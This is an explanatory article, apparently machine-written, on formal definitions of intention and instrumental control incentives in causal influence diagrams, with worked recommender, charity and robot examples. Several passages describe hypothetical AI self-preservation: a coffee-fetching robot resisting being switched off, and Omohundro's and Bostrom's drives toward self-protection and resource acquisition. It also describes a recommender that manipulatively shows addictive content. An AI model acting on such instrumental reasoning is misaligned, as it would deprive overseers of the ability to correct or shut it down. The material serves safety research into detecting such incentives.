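# Intended outcomes, instrumental goals and control incentives in causal models of agents

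## Causal models of a decision, and what an instrumental goal is

A causal model of an agent describes a decision mathematically. It specifies what the agent can choose, what it knows when it chooses, what its choice affects, and which results count as success. AI safety researchers use such models to study which of an action's effects the agent acted to bring about. This is an old question, and judgements of manipulation, deception and blame all depend partly on the answer. Machine learning researchers have often hedged by writing that an AI system acts "as if" it were pursuing something, but it is not very clear what that means.

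*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive over a variable when the success of every optimal way of acting depends on how the agent's decision influences that variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action to some alternative were that outcome guaranteed. The paper also proves that a single check on a diagram of the decision shows where either an instrumental control incentive or an intention can arise. Both definitions use the same formal vocabulary. The ordinary distinctions behind it are described first, followed by a small example that introduces the vocabulary itself.

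### Final goals, instrumental goals and side effects

Ward and colleagues use the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. The loss of the car is a *side effect* because it played no part in his decision to light the fire, even though he caused it and foresaw it.

The payout, too, is presumably a means to something else Bob wants. He might want to clear a debt so that he can live in comfort. Something an agent pursues as a means to a further end is an *instrumental goal*, and something it pursues for its own sake is a *final goal*. Both kinds of goal explain the action, but side effects do not. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, treat the fact that consequences drive an agent's behaviour as the most important mark of an agent. In their example, Mr Jones turns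 on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and he would probably leave it off if the grass needed no water.

A plan with many steps contains several instrumental goals. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. To do this, it has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. No designer gave it the last goal, which follows from the task because the robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

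This case drew AI researchers to the subject. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them, so giving a system harmless goals would not be enough to make it harmless. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later condensed the argument to the example of a system whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to avoid being turned off because being turned off means playing no chess.

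Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea in terms of final and instrumental goals. An agent that places no final value on its own survival may still have an instrumental reason to survive, if its goal lies in the future and it can do more to achieve that goal by surviving. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, though how wide that range is remains in dispute. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt inner urge. His example was filing taxes, which is an instrumental goal for most people in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, though hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

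None of this gives a definition that a researcher could apply to a particular system. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) remarks that nobody had formally defined a convergent instrumental goal, and that its relation to an agent's intentions or incentives was unclear. Progress on this requires a way to write down a decision problem so that "the agent did this in order to bring about that" is either true or false.

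### The recommender, as a diagram and as a model

Ward and colleagues adapted the example from earlier work on recommender systems. A program picks content for a user and tries to maximise the time the user spends watching. The user prefers either comedy or drama, with probability 0.5 each, and the program knows which because it has inferred the preference from past interactions. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content matches the preference or is addictive, and not otherwise. The program's utility, the number it tries to maximise, is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

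A *causal influence diagram* shows the structure of such a problem without the numbers. It has one node for each variable. Here the variables are the user's taste (*X*), the program's decision (*D*), whether the user watches (*H*) and the utility (*U*). By convention, decisions are squares or rectangles, utilities are diamonds, and the remaining variables, called chance variables, are circles. Arrows run from causes to effects, so taste and decision both point to watching, and watching points to utility. Another arrow runs from taste to the decision. Arrows into a decision are called *information links*, and they show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The arrows may not form a cycle.

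The same diagram fits many different users, even someone who watches only what they dislike. This generality is useful because a conclusion drawn from the diagram alone holds whatever the details are, and the details of real systems are often unknown. The drawback, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that a diagram does not help compare the strength of two incentives.

To get numbers from the diagram, we add a *structural function* for every variable except the decision. This function is a rule that computes the variable from its causes. In the example, the user watches if the decision matches their taste or is addictive, and otherwise doesn't. Utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. The functions are deterministic, so all randomness comes from background factors outside the diagram, each with its own probability distribution. The only background factor that matters in this example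 is the coin toss that determines the user's taste. The diagram, functions and probabilities together form a *structural causal influence model*, or model for short.

A *setting* is one complete way the random factors can turn out. The recommender has two settings that matter, each with probability 0.5. The user likes comedy in one and drama in the other. The setting and the program's behaviour together determine everything else. For example, if the user likes drama and the program shows a comedy, the user does not watch and utility is 0. Several later definitions concern outcomes in a particular setting, rather than averages over settings.

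### Policies and what they earn

The agent supplies the structural function for its decision. This function is called a *policy*, and it gives the agent's decision for each thing it may observe. The program can observe two tastes and has three kinds of content to offer, so there are nine possible policies. The *expected utility* of a policy is its utility averaged over the settings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the expected utility of "always show comedy" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The expected utilities of all nine policies are as follows.

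| Shown to a comedy fan | Drama fan gets comedy | Drama fan gets drama | Drama fan gets addictive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Drama | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Addictive content | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Ward and colleagues identify two optimal policies here, a "helpful" one that matches the user's taste and a "manipulative" one that always shows addictive content. Both have an expected utility of 1. The two hybrids in the table, which match the taste of one kind of user and show addictive content to the other, are also optimal, though the paper does not discuss them. Expected utility therefore does not distinguish a helpful recommender from a manipulative one in this model.

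Without the information link, the program would not know the user's taste and would have to show everyone the same thing. "Always comedy" and "always drama" would then earn 0.5 each. The manipulative policy, "always addictive", would still earn 1, so it would be the only optimal policy left.

Policies in this framework are deterministic, but this is not much of a restriction, because an agent that should randomise can be given a private coin flip to observe.

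### Interventions

An *intervention* replaces one or more of the model's structural functions and leaves the rest unchanged. In the simplest kind, the new function is a constant. For example, if we set the decision to comedy, the expected utility is 0.5, whatever policy the program had. If we instead set watching to "yes", every policy in the table has an expected utility of 1, even the one that shows people exactly what they dislike.

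Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the program always shows comedy, so only users who like comedy watch. Observing that someone watched then proves that they like comedy. But forcing someone to watch doesn't change their taste, so the probability that they like comedy stays at 0.5. The arrows in a causal influence diagram show that causation runs from taste to watching and not the other way.

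An intervention can also replace one rule with another. Ward and colleagues consider a user who is not tempted by addictive content and watches only when the content matches their taste. The matching policy still earns 1, but "always addictive" earns 0. If a program that had been showing addictive content can choose again knowing about the change, it will switch to matching and earn 1. If its policy is already fixed, it will keep showing addictive content, which the user will ignore. MacDermott and colleagues call interventions *pre-policy* if the program can respond to them and *post-policy* if it can't. The distinction is important for inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour.

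### If one variable alone had behaved differently

The last tool is the *nested counterfactual*, which is the utility the agent would have received if one variable alone had behaved as though the agent had taken another decision. An action usually affects utility by several routes at once, and the nested counterfactual isolates the route through one effect, so that we can ask whether the agent acted for the sake of that effect. For watching, with *d* as the other decision, it is written $U_{H_d}$.

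The calculation goes one setting at a time. Take the program that matches the user's taste, with "show comedy" as the other decision:

1. In the setting where the user likes comedy, showing a comedy would lead to watching. Hold watching at "yes". Utility is 1.
2. In the setting where the user likes drama, showing a comedy would lead to not watching. Hold watching at "no", even though the program is in fact showing a drama. Utility is 0.
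3. Average over the two settings. The result is 0.5, against the 1 that the program actually earns.

So the result depends on how watching responds to the program's decision. If the other decision had been "show addictive content", the result would have stayed at 1, because the user watches either way.

In this model, the nested counterfactual gives the same utility as forcing the program to show comedy, because the decision affects utility only through watching. The two values differ once the decision also affects utility in another way. Suppose, as an addition to the published example, that the program pays a fee of 0.2 for each addictive item. "Always addictive" now earns 0.8. Forcing the program to show comedy gives 0.5, because half the users stop watching but there is no fee. The nested counterfactual gives 0.3, because half the users stop watching, as they would have with comedy, but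 the program still shows addictive content and pays the fee. Only the nested counterfactual isolates how much utility the program would lose through the change in watching.

The same tool identifies side effects. Say there is again no fee, and addictive content makes the user late for work, which the program's utility ignores. If lateness alone behaved as though the program had shown comedy, the user would arrive on time and the program's utility would still be 1. The same test on the user's taste also gives 1, because the program's decision cannot change that taste. The program could not be acting for the sake of either. The test can only be applied to lateness if someone has included it in the model. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agency, which on their account is relative to the variables in the model. If Mr Jones's sprinkler is broken, he has no agency in a model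 that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still do things the model leaves out, such as walk around his garden.

A serious objection to nested counterfactuals, which Carey reports, is that these "cross-world" quantities rest on assumptions no experiment could test, even in principle. They combine what happens under one decision with what would have happened under another in the same setting, and nobody ever observes both. A variant of the recommender example shows the problem. Suppose the only content is comedy and drama, and a researcher cannot see users' tastes. On one hypothesis, half the users watch only comedy and half watch only drama. On another, half are in the mood to watch anything and half are in the mood to watch nothing. If the researcher shows a random sample of users either comedies or dramas, half will watch on either hypothesis. But a user who watched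 a comedy would not have watched a drama in its place on the first hypothesis, and would have on the second. Giving one item to each user cannot show which hypothesis is true.

Carey notes that data can often bound such quantities even when they cannot determine them exactly, and his thesis uses the quantities anyway. The problem also does not arise in the original recommender, where the nested counterfactual for watching equals the result of an ordinary intervention, which an experimenter could measure directly. But the problem still means that a model has to contain more than experimental results, because someone has to know or assume the functions themselves.

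### Whose model, and how many decisions

A model can represent the world or the agent's beliefs about the world, and the two may differ. Suppose the program wrongly believes that drama fans are happy to watch comedies too. "Always comedy" is then optimal in the model of its beliefs, where it earns 1, but it earns only 0.5 in the model of the world. An observer who has only the model of the world would think the program was bad at maximising watch-time, when it is in fact choosing optimally given a false belief. Ward and colleagues define intention using the model of the agent's beliefs, because what people intend is usually thought to depend on what they believe and want. They use the model of the world to infer intentions from behaviour, because the beliefs of a real AI system are hard to examine.

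The formal results of both papers assume a model with exactly one decision, which is less restrictive than it sounds. One decision is enough to describe supervised learning, where a system makes a prediction and receives a score for it, or a bandit problem, where a system picks one of several options and immediately collects a reward. The decision can also represent the choice of a whole policy in a problem with many steps. For a recommender that serves the same user for a month, each option at the decision node would be a complete rule that takes any viewing history and gives the next item to show.

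With this approach, we can analyze what the rule as a whole was for, but not separately why the program showed a particular item on the third evening. Everitt and colleagues mention another method from the earlier literature that assumes a fixed policy for every later decision, so that those decisions become ordinary variables and only the first remains a choice. Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work.

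## How intention is defined by guaranteeing the outcome

Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother. Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention on this idea. Informally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to bring about that outcome. The definition covers the intention *with which* someone acts, as in "she watered them in order to make them grow", but not whether Alice tipped the can deliberately or what she plans to do next week.

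The plain version of the definition gives the right result for Bob's garage fire. Bob would have had no reason to start the fire if the payout had been guaranteed, but he would still have started it if the loss of Alice's car had been guaranteed. He therefore intends the payout but not the loss of the car.

The definition can also count one outcome of a variable as intended and another as unintended. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Death was already certain without the operation, so guaranteeing it would not make withholding surgery more attractive. If the patient survives, the surgeon did intend that outcome, because a guarantee of survival would have made the operation pointless.

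Lawyers call this *direct intent*, which covers only outcomes the agent wants, at least as a means. *Indirect intent* also covers the almost certain side effects of getting them. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it directly intends the plane's destruction and indirectly intends the deaths of those on board. The definition here covers only direct intent, so it does not count those deaths as intended and would not be enough by itself to convict the bomber of murder.

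### Several reasons at once

The plain version fails when an agent has several reasons to act and would still act without one of them. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and wants the tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would be worth the money. The charity also signs her up to its newsletter, which she doesn't care about.

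Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to Alice and the donation costs her 3 (these numbers are not in the published example). Donating then earns her 6 − 3 = 3, and keeping the money earns 0. If we guarantee her the tax deduction, keeping the money earns 2, which is still less than 3, so she still donates. The same is true of the other two benefits. So according to the plain version, Alice intends none of the three benefits, even though she donated to get them.

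We can fix this by guaranteeing sets of outcomes. If we guarantee any two of the benefits, keeping the money earns 4 and Alice has no reason to donate. Each of these pairs is a *smallest set*, meaning that if we drop either member, she goes back to donating. (A smallest set contains nothing superfluous, but other sets that work may have fewer members.) An agent intends an outcome if it belongs to at least one smallest set, so Alice intends all three benefits. She does not intend the newsletter, because we can drop it from any set without changing what she would do.

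The definition can ignore minor reasons. Suppose the charity also sends donors a pen, which Alice values at 0.5, so donating now earns her 3.5. If two of the main benefits were guaranteed, she would get 4 without donating, so she would stop. She would still donate if only one of them and the pen were guaranteed, because not donating would then earn her 2.5. The pen therefore belongs to no smallest set, and the definition treats it like the newsletter, even though she likes it. I think this is defensible for the pen, but one might have expected the definition to give minor reasons a small weight.

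### Outcomes that would sometimes happen anyway

A further difficulty is that an agent can get what it wants by chance. In another of the paper's examples, a spy in an enemy navy sends signals that lead its submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or west. Sometimes the signal does not arrive and the submarines go in a random direction. If they enter the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted, but not because of anything he did.

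Suppose the signal arrives with probability 0.8, and a submarine that receives no signal hits the mines half the time. Signalling the minefield then succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, while signalling the safe side succeeds only by luck, with probability 0.1. If we guarantee that the submarines go wherever they would have gone under the spy's actual policy, signalling the safe side also succeeds with probability 0.9. The probability is still 0.9 if we give this guarantee only in the settings where the signal arrives, because in the other settings the spy's choice of signal doesn't affect where the submarines go.

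So the set of settings must also be minimal. The spy intends the submarines to go east in the settings where the mines lie east and the signal arrives, and west in those where the mines lie west and the signal arrives, but he does not intend the lucky hits.

### The full definition

Write $\pi$ for the policy the agent actually follows and $\hat\pi$ for a reference policy, which comes from a *reference set* of policies the agent could have followed instead. Choose a set of variables $Y$ and, for each variable in it, the settings in which to guarantee its outcome. Call this whole collection of settings $W$. The agent intends the outcome of a variable $O$ in a setting $e$ if some choice meets three conditions:

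1. $Y$ contains $O$, and the settings chosen for $O$ include $e$.
2. For some reference policy $\hat\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big].$$

3. Removing any variable from $Y$, or any setting from $W$, makes the inequality fail.

The left side is the expected utility of the agent's actual policy. The right side is the expected utility the reference policy would have if the chosen variables, in the chosen settings, took the values they would have had under the actual policy. Everything else follows from the reference policy as usual. When the right side is at least as large as the left, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer its actual policy to the reference policy.

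This definition changes the agent's policy but keeps the chosen variables as they were under the original policy. The nested counterfactual does the reverse, keeping the policy and letting one variable behave as though the agent had decided differently. Carey calls this definition *additive* intention and pairs it with a *subtractive* version, in which the actual policy loses its influence over the variables.

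We calculate both sides of the inequality in the model of the agent's beliefs.

### The recommender's intentions

In the recommender example, "always addictive" earns 1. The table shows what four reference policies earn, first on their own and then with watching guaranteed for some or all users.

| Reference policy | No guarantee | Comedy fans watch | Drama fans watch | Everyone watches | Smallest set of settings |
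|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Drama fans |
| Always drama | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Comedy fans |
| Show each user the genre they dislike | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Both |
| Match the taste | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None needed |

Compared with "always comedy", the program intends drama fans to watch. It does not intend comedy fans to watch, because they would have watched the comedy anyway. Compared with "always drama", the reverse is true. If both policies are in the reference set, the program intends watching in both settings, because the definition requires only that some reference policy meet the conditions.

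When the reference policy is "match the taste", the program intends nothing. The two policies earn the same, so the inequality already holds before we guarantee any outcome. Carey explicitly requires the reference policy to earn strictly less than the actual one, a condition he regards as implicit in the original definition.

So intention is relative to a reference policy, and the question "Why did the program show addictive content?" is incomplete without one. The program chose addictive content over showing everyone comedy in order to make drama fans watch, but its utility doesn't explain why it chose addictive content over what each user likes. A worried user probably has this second comparison in mind, and a slight change to the model would provide an explanation. Suppose addictive content keeps people watching a little longer, for a utility of 1.1. Matching each user's taste still gives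 a utility of 1, and reaches 1.1 only if we guarantee the longer viewing for both kinds of user. The program then intends the longer viewing in both settings.

In the original model, the helpful policy also intends drama fans to watch. It earns 1 and "always comedy" earns 0.5, but the two would earn the same if drama fans were guaranteed to watch. A program that serves its users well and one that hooks them therefore intend the same outcome, and the model has no other variable to distinguish them.

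### Choosing the reference set

The reference set comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018). *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* gives the definition of intention that Ward and colleagues adapted, and one of its examples shows how much can depend on the reference set. A man can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life saved at 10, and he subtracts 10.5 for ruined shoes and 1 for the trouble of any rescue. Saving George has a net value of 9, saving Tom and Jim 8.5, and doing nothing 0, so he saves George.

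If the alternative is doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to keep his shoes dry, since they would have stayed dry anyway. He does intend to keep them dry if the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, because a guarantee of dry shoes would raise the value of that option from 8.5 to 19. A reference set that omits saving Tom and Jim therefore misses the worst of his reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including both the default action, which is often to do nothing, and the action society regards as moral.

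The three definitions also differ in how they combine several reference policies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action with the best alternative in the set, Ward and colleagues ask whether some alternative meets the conditions, and Carey requires the intention to hold relative to every alternative. Suppose the reference set contains "always comedy" and "match the taste". Ward and colleagues' rule implies that the program with the addictive policy intends drama fans to watch. The other two rules imply that it intends nothing, because of the tie with "match the taste".

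Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed that comparing a choice with the best alternative can give an odd result. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1. He picks a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, which earns 8, over one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, which earns 6. He could also do nothing. If the 5 schools are guaranteed, the other programme earns 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch to it. The schools alone are therefore a smallest set. Guaranteeing the 4 clinics does not make any alternative as good, so the clinics belong to no smallest set, which implies that Daniel doesn't care about them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by comparing his choice only with doing nothing, and he then intends both. The rule of Ward and colleagues gives the same answer even with the other programme among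 the alternatives, because a comparison with doing nothing is enough.

### Unlikely outcomes

Hal Ashton's 2022 paper on definitions of intent for algorithms set out seven requirements for such a definition. According to Ward and colleagues, one is that an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely, since otherwise people could commit speculative crimes freely. Ward and colleagues consider this requirement met because their definition allows an intended outcome to have any probability above zero.

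That is true of the surgeon, who can intend a very unlikely recovery. But rare settings can drop out, as Alice's pen did. Suppose half of users like comedy, 40% like drama and 10% like documentaries, the recommender cannot observe which, and showing addictive content lowers its utility by 0.2. The best policy is "always addictive", with an expected utility of 0.8. "Always comedy" has an expected utility of 0.5. Guaranteeing that drama fans watch raises this to 0.9, which exceeds 0.8, while guaranteeing that documentary fans watch raises it only to 0.6. The smallest set therefore contains only the drama fans.

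Documentary fans are also absent from the smallest set if we compare with "always drama" or "always documentary". So the program never intends them to watch, although it gains from them just as it gains from the others. Their low probability excludes them. If there were as many documentary fans as drama fans, the definition would apply to both groups in the same way.

### Means and ends

Ashton also requires *means-end consistency*. An agent that directly intends a final result also intends any intermediate results its actions must bring about first. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with the coffee-fetching robot.

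Suppose coffee arrives exactly when a robot gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and is still switched on, and someone will switch the robot off unless it resists. The robot's utility is 1 if coffee arrives and 0 otherwise, so carrying out the whole plan yields 1 and doing nothing yields 0. If the coffee were guaranteed, doing nothing would also yield 1, so the robot intends the coffee. Guaranteeing that the robot gets the beans, runs the machine and stays on has the same effect, because coffee follows from these three outcomes. If any one of these guarantees were removed, doing nothing would yield 0 again. The three outcomes therefore form another minimal set, and the robot intends each of them.

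The robot intends to stay on only in settings where someone would otherwise have switched it off. In settings where nobody would try to switch it off, it would stay on even if it did nothing, so a guarantee would be unnecessary.

Ward and colleagues support means-end consistency with this example but do not prove that it always holds. It can fail when the agent dislikes the means. Suppose a homeowner can accept or refuse a contractor's package deal. The contractor will mend the homeowner's fence, which the homeowner values at 1.5, and fell an old tree he is fond of, a loss he values at 2. Felling the tree will let light into his kitchen, which he values at another 1.5. The package has a net value of 1 to him, so he accepts.

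If we guarantee either the light or the mended fence, refusing is worth 1.5, so he intends each of them. If we guarantee that the tree comes down, refusing is worth only −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and he would still accept. Guaranteeing both the felled tree and the fence would raise the value of refusing to 1, but guaranteeing the fence alone is enough, so the tree is superfluous. By this definition, he intends the light but not the felling of the tree, even though felling it is the only way he can get the light. But most people would say he had the tree felled to let in the light, even if he regretted it.

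Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit Sander Beckers with an example of the opposite failure. A student can study, which lowers her utility by 1 but brings good grades and, through them, a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each. She would still study for the grades if only the job were guaranteed, but she would not study if the grades were guaranteed, because the job follows from them. By this definition, she therefore intends the grades but not the job, though she values both equally. The same calculation applies to Ward and colleagues' definition.

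Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades and attaching the value of the grades to that variable. Accomplishment and the job then form a smallest set, so she intends both, and she still intends the grades as a means to them. This works, but it makes whether she intends to get a job depend on how finely the modeller divides the variables.

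### What the decision actually caused

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model, which is why an agent can't intend the weather.

Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event. A decision can cause an event that would have happened without it, if there was a backup. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, so checking whether it would have shattered without her throw is not enough to identify the cause. The definition they use therefore allows us to hold other variables at their actual values. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. A decision is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and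 some other decision would have changed the outcome, with some set of other variables (possibly empty) held at their actual values.

The proof uses the requirement that nothing in a smallest set is superfluous:

1. Suppose the agent intends the outcome of $O$ in setting $e$. Then some smallest collection of guarantees includes $O$ in that setting.
2. Remove the guarantee on $O$ in $e$ and keep all the others. Let the agent follow the reference policy.
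3. If $O$ still took its actual value in $e$, the guarantee we removed would have been superfluous, and the collection would not have been a smallest one. So $O$ takes a different value.
4. The remaining guarantees hold other variables at the values they actually took in $e$. So a different decision, with these variables held fixed, would have changed the outcome. This makes the agent's decision an actual cause.

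An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot affect. If no decision could change the outcome in the agent's model, whatever else we held fixed, step 3 is impossible.

The published proof is shorter than this one. It holds no other variables fixed and concludes that the outcome would have been different under the reference policy. Ward and colleagues then state a stronger form of the corollary, that an agent never intends an outcome that would be the same under every policy. This form holds when each smallest set contains one variable, but it can fail when a set contains several.

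Suppose a traveller chooses a skiing package over a beach package. The travel agency supplies skis or swimwear to match, so her kit suits the destination either way. She values owning skis at 1 and having suitable kit at 1, so skiing is worth 2 to her and the beach is worth 1. If we guarantee only the skis, the beach is still worth 1, because her kit no longer suits it. If we guarantee only suitable kit, the beach is also worth 1, because she has no skis. Both guarantees are needed to make the beach worth 2, as much as skiing. She therefore intends to have suitable kit, even though she would have had it with either package. Her decision still counts as an actual cause of having suitable kit, because if we hold the skis fixed, choosing the beach would have made her kit unsuitable, so the theorem still holds, but the corollary needs the weaker wording.

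The converse of the theorem does not hold. Bob did not intend the loss of Alice's car, even though his fire was an actual cause of it, both in his own model and in the world.

The restriction to the agent's own model also matters because false beliefs can affect what an agent intends. If Alice doesn't know that her plants are plastic, she still waters them with the intention of making them grow, even though they can't. This fits Ashton's requirement that intent should not depend on success. False beliefs can also remove an intention. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian is someone else, so running him over does nothing to bring about the uncle's death. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death,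 but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

### The user who falls asleep

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition already has the reference set, the guarantee and the smallest set of variables. It builds on earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and others that used influence diagrams and compared an action with all its alternatives. The 2018 definition lacks the smallest set of settings. Because it guarantees a variable's outcome in every setting at once, it shows that an agent intends to *affect* a variable but not which outcome the agent intends. For example, a doctor who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die.

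Under a further definition, an agent intends to *bring about* a particular outcome of a variable if it intends to affect that variable and the outcome is the best of those it considers possible under its action. For the doctor, that outcome is the patient's recovery.

Ward and colleagues object that the best possible outcome may be one the agent has no influence over. Suppose the recommender's user has a 0.2 probability of being asleep with the app running, and is otherwise equally likely to want comedy or drama. A sleeping user adds three hours of watch-time whatever the program shows, and an awake user watches for one hour or not at all. The expected watch-time is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4 hours for "always addictive" and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 hour for "always comedy".

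Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends to affect watch-time, because guaranteeing it in every setting raises "always comedy" to 1.4. The best outcome is three hours, so the program intends to bring about three hours. But watch-time reaches three hours only when the user is asleep, and the program cannot make anyone fall asleep. The one hour that an awake drama fan watches does not count as intended, even though it is the whole advantage of addictive content over comedy.

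Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite answers. Guaranteeing one hour for awake drama fans is enough to raise "always comedy" to 1.4, so the program intends that hour. Guaranteeing the three hours for sleeping users would be unnecessary, so the program doesn't intend them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner were not quite satisfied with looking only at the best outcome. They found it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, and thought "hopes" was a better word when the outcome is a matter of chance. They suggested that an agent might hope for all reasonably good outcomes, not just the best. This would include the awake drama fan's hour again, but it would also still include the sleeping user's three hours. The definition from Ward and colleagues is also strange in the lottery case, because it implies that someone who buys a ticket intends to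 win in the setting where the ticket wins.

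## Control incentives and the graphical test they share with intention

All the definitions of intention start from the policy an agent actually follows. Before a system is trained, it has no such policy to examine, but a designer may still want to know which parts of the world the system would find it useful to influence. Control incentives can help answer this question because they depend only on the decision problem and on what all its optimal policies have in common. We can therefore work them out without knowing which optimal policy the system will learn.

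### From value of control to control incentives

Decision analysts have long used a related idea, the *value of control*. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting the variable itself. More exactly, suppose the agent can choose a new structural function $g$ for the variable as well as a policy $\pi$. The variable has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_g],$$

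where $U_g$ is the utility once $g$ has replaced the variable's original function.

A 2019 framework used value of control as its definition of an "intervention incentive". *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objected that this definition includes events the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would win at once if its opponent resigned, so it has an intervention incentive on immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could cause the resignation. Value of control therefore overstates the incentives that shape the program's play.

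Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. If she could prevent illness by magic, more students would attend and the results would improve, so illness has positive value of control. Putting the lecture online doesn't affect who falls ill, but it does affect attendance and, through attendance, the results. Carey and colleagues therefore switched from asking what the agent would gain by setting a variable to any value it liked to asking how its utility would change if that variable alone responded to a different decision. The second question uses the nested counterfactual introduced earlier.

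A variable can have positive value of control without a control incentive, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the recommender can show only comedy or drama and cannot observe the user's taste. The most it can earn is 0.5. If it could set everyone's taste to comedy, it would earn 1, so taste has positive value of control. But there is no control incentive on taste, because nothing the recommender shows will change it.

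In the original example, the program knows the user's taste and already earns the maximum utility of 1. Setting watching to "yes" directly would add nothing, so watching has no value of control. But the program earns its utility entirely through its influence on watching, so there is a control incentive on watching, as the calculation below confirms.

Everitt and colleagues added the word "instrumental" to the name in 2021, because control of the variable is a tool for gaining utility.

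### The definition, applied to watching

Let $O$ be a variable, $d$ a decision, and $\text{obs}$ whatever the agent observes before it decides. Given that observation, there is a control incentive on $O$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{O_d} \mid \text{obs}] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{obs}].$$

The right side is the expected utility of the optimal policy, given the observation. On the left side, the agent still follows that policy, but $O$ alone takes the value it would have had if the decision had been $d$. The difference between the two sides is called a *natural indirect effect*, the part of a cause's effect that passes through one intermediate variable.

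In the recommender example, the observation is the user's taste. The table first shows the program's utility under an optimal policy, then what that utility would be if only watching responded to each of the three possible decisions.

| User's taste | Actual utility | Watching responds to comedy | Watching responds to drama | Watching responds to addictive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
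| Drama | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For a comedy fan, utility drops to 0 if watching takes the value it would have had if the program had shown a drama. For a drama fan, the same happens with a comedy. These utilities are the same under all four optimal policies, because utility depends only on whether the user watches. There is therefore a control incentive on watching for both kinds of user.

The last column shows no change, because everyone watches addictive content. So it matters whether the definition requires a difference for every $d$ or only for some $d$, which Everitt and colleagues do not specify. Carey and colleagues had required a difference for at least one alternative decision, and Ward and colleagues do the same when restating the definition. This seems the right reading, because otherwise the addictive option would remove the control incentive on watching merely by being as good as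 the optimal policy.

The restatement by Ward and colleagues also averages over everything the agent might observe, which can hide an incentive. Suppose a café owner checks the weather and decides whether to open. Opening earns 2 from indoor customers and also puts tables on the pavement, which earn another 1 on dry days and lose 1 on wet days. Dry and wet days are equally likely. Opening earns 3 on a dry day and 1 on a wet day, and staying closed earns 0, so the owner always opens. If the tables alone behaved as though the café were closed, she would earn 2 every day. That is 1 less than she actually earns on dry days and 1 more than she earns on wet days, so the differences cancel out in the average. There is therefore a control incentive on the tables in either kind of weather under the definition of Everitt and colleagues, but none under the averaged version. The graphical test described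 below is the same for both versions.

### "Differs" and "every optimal policy"

In the introduction to his thesis, Carey describes a control incentive as present when an agent can increase its expected utility by influencing a variable. This matches what the name suggests, but the formal definition is broader. It only requires utility to differ, so it also covers cases where the agent's influence on the variable lowers its expected utility.

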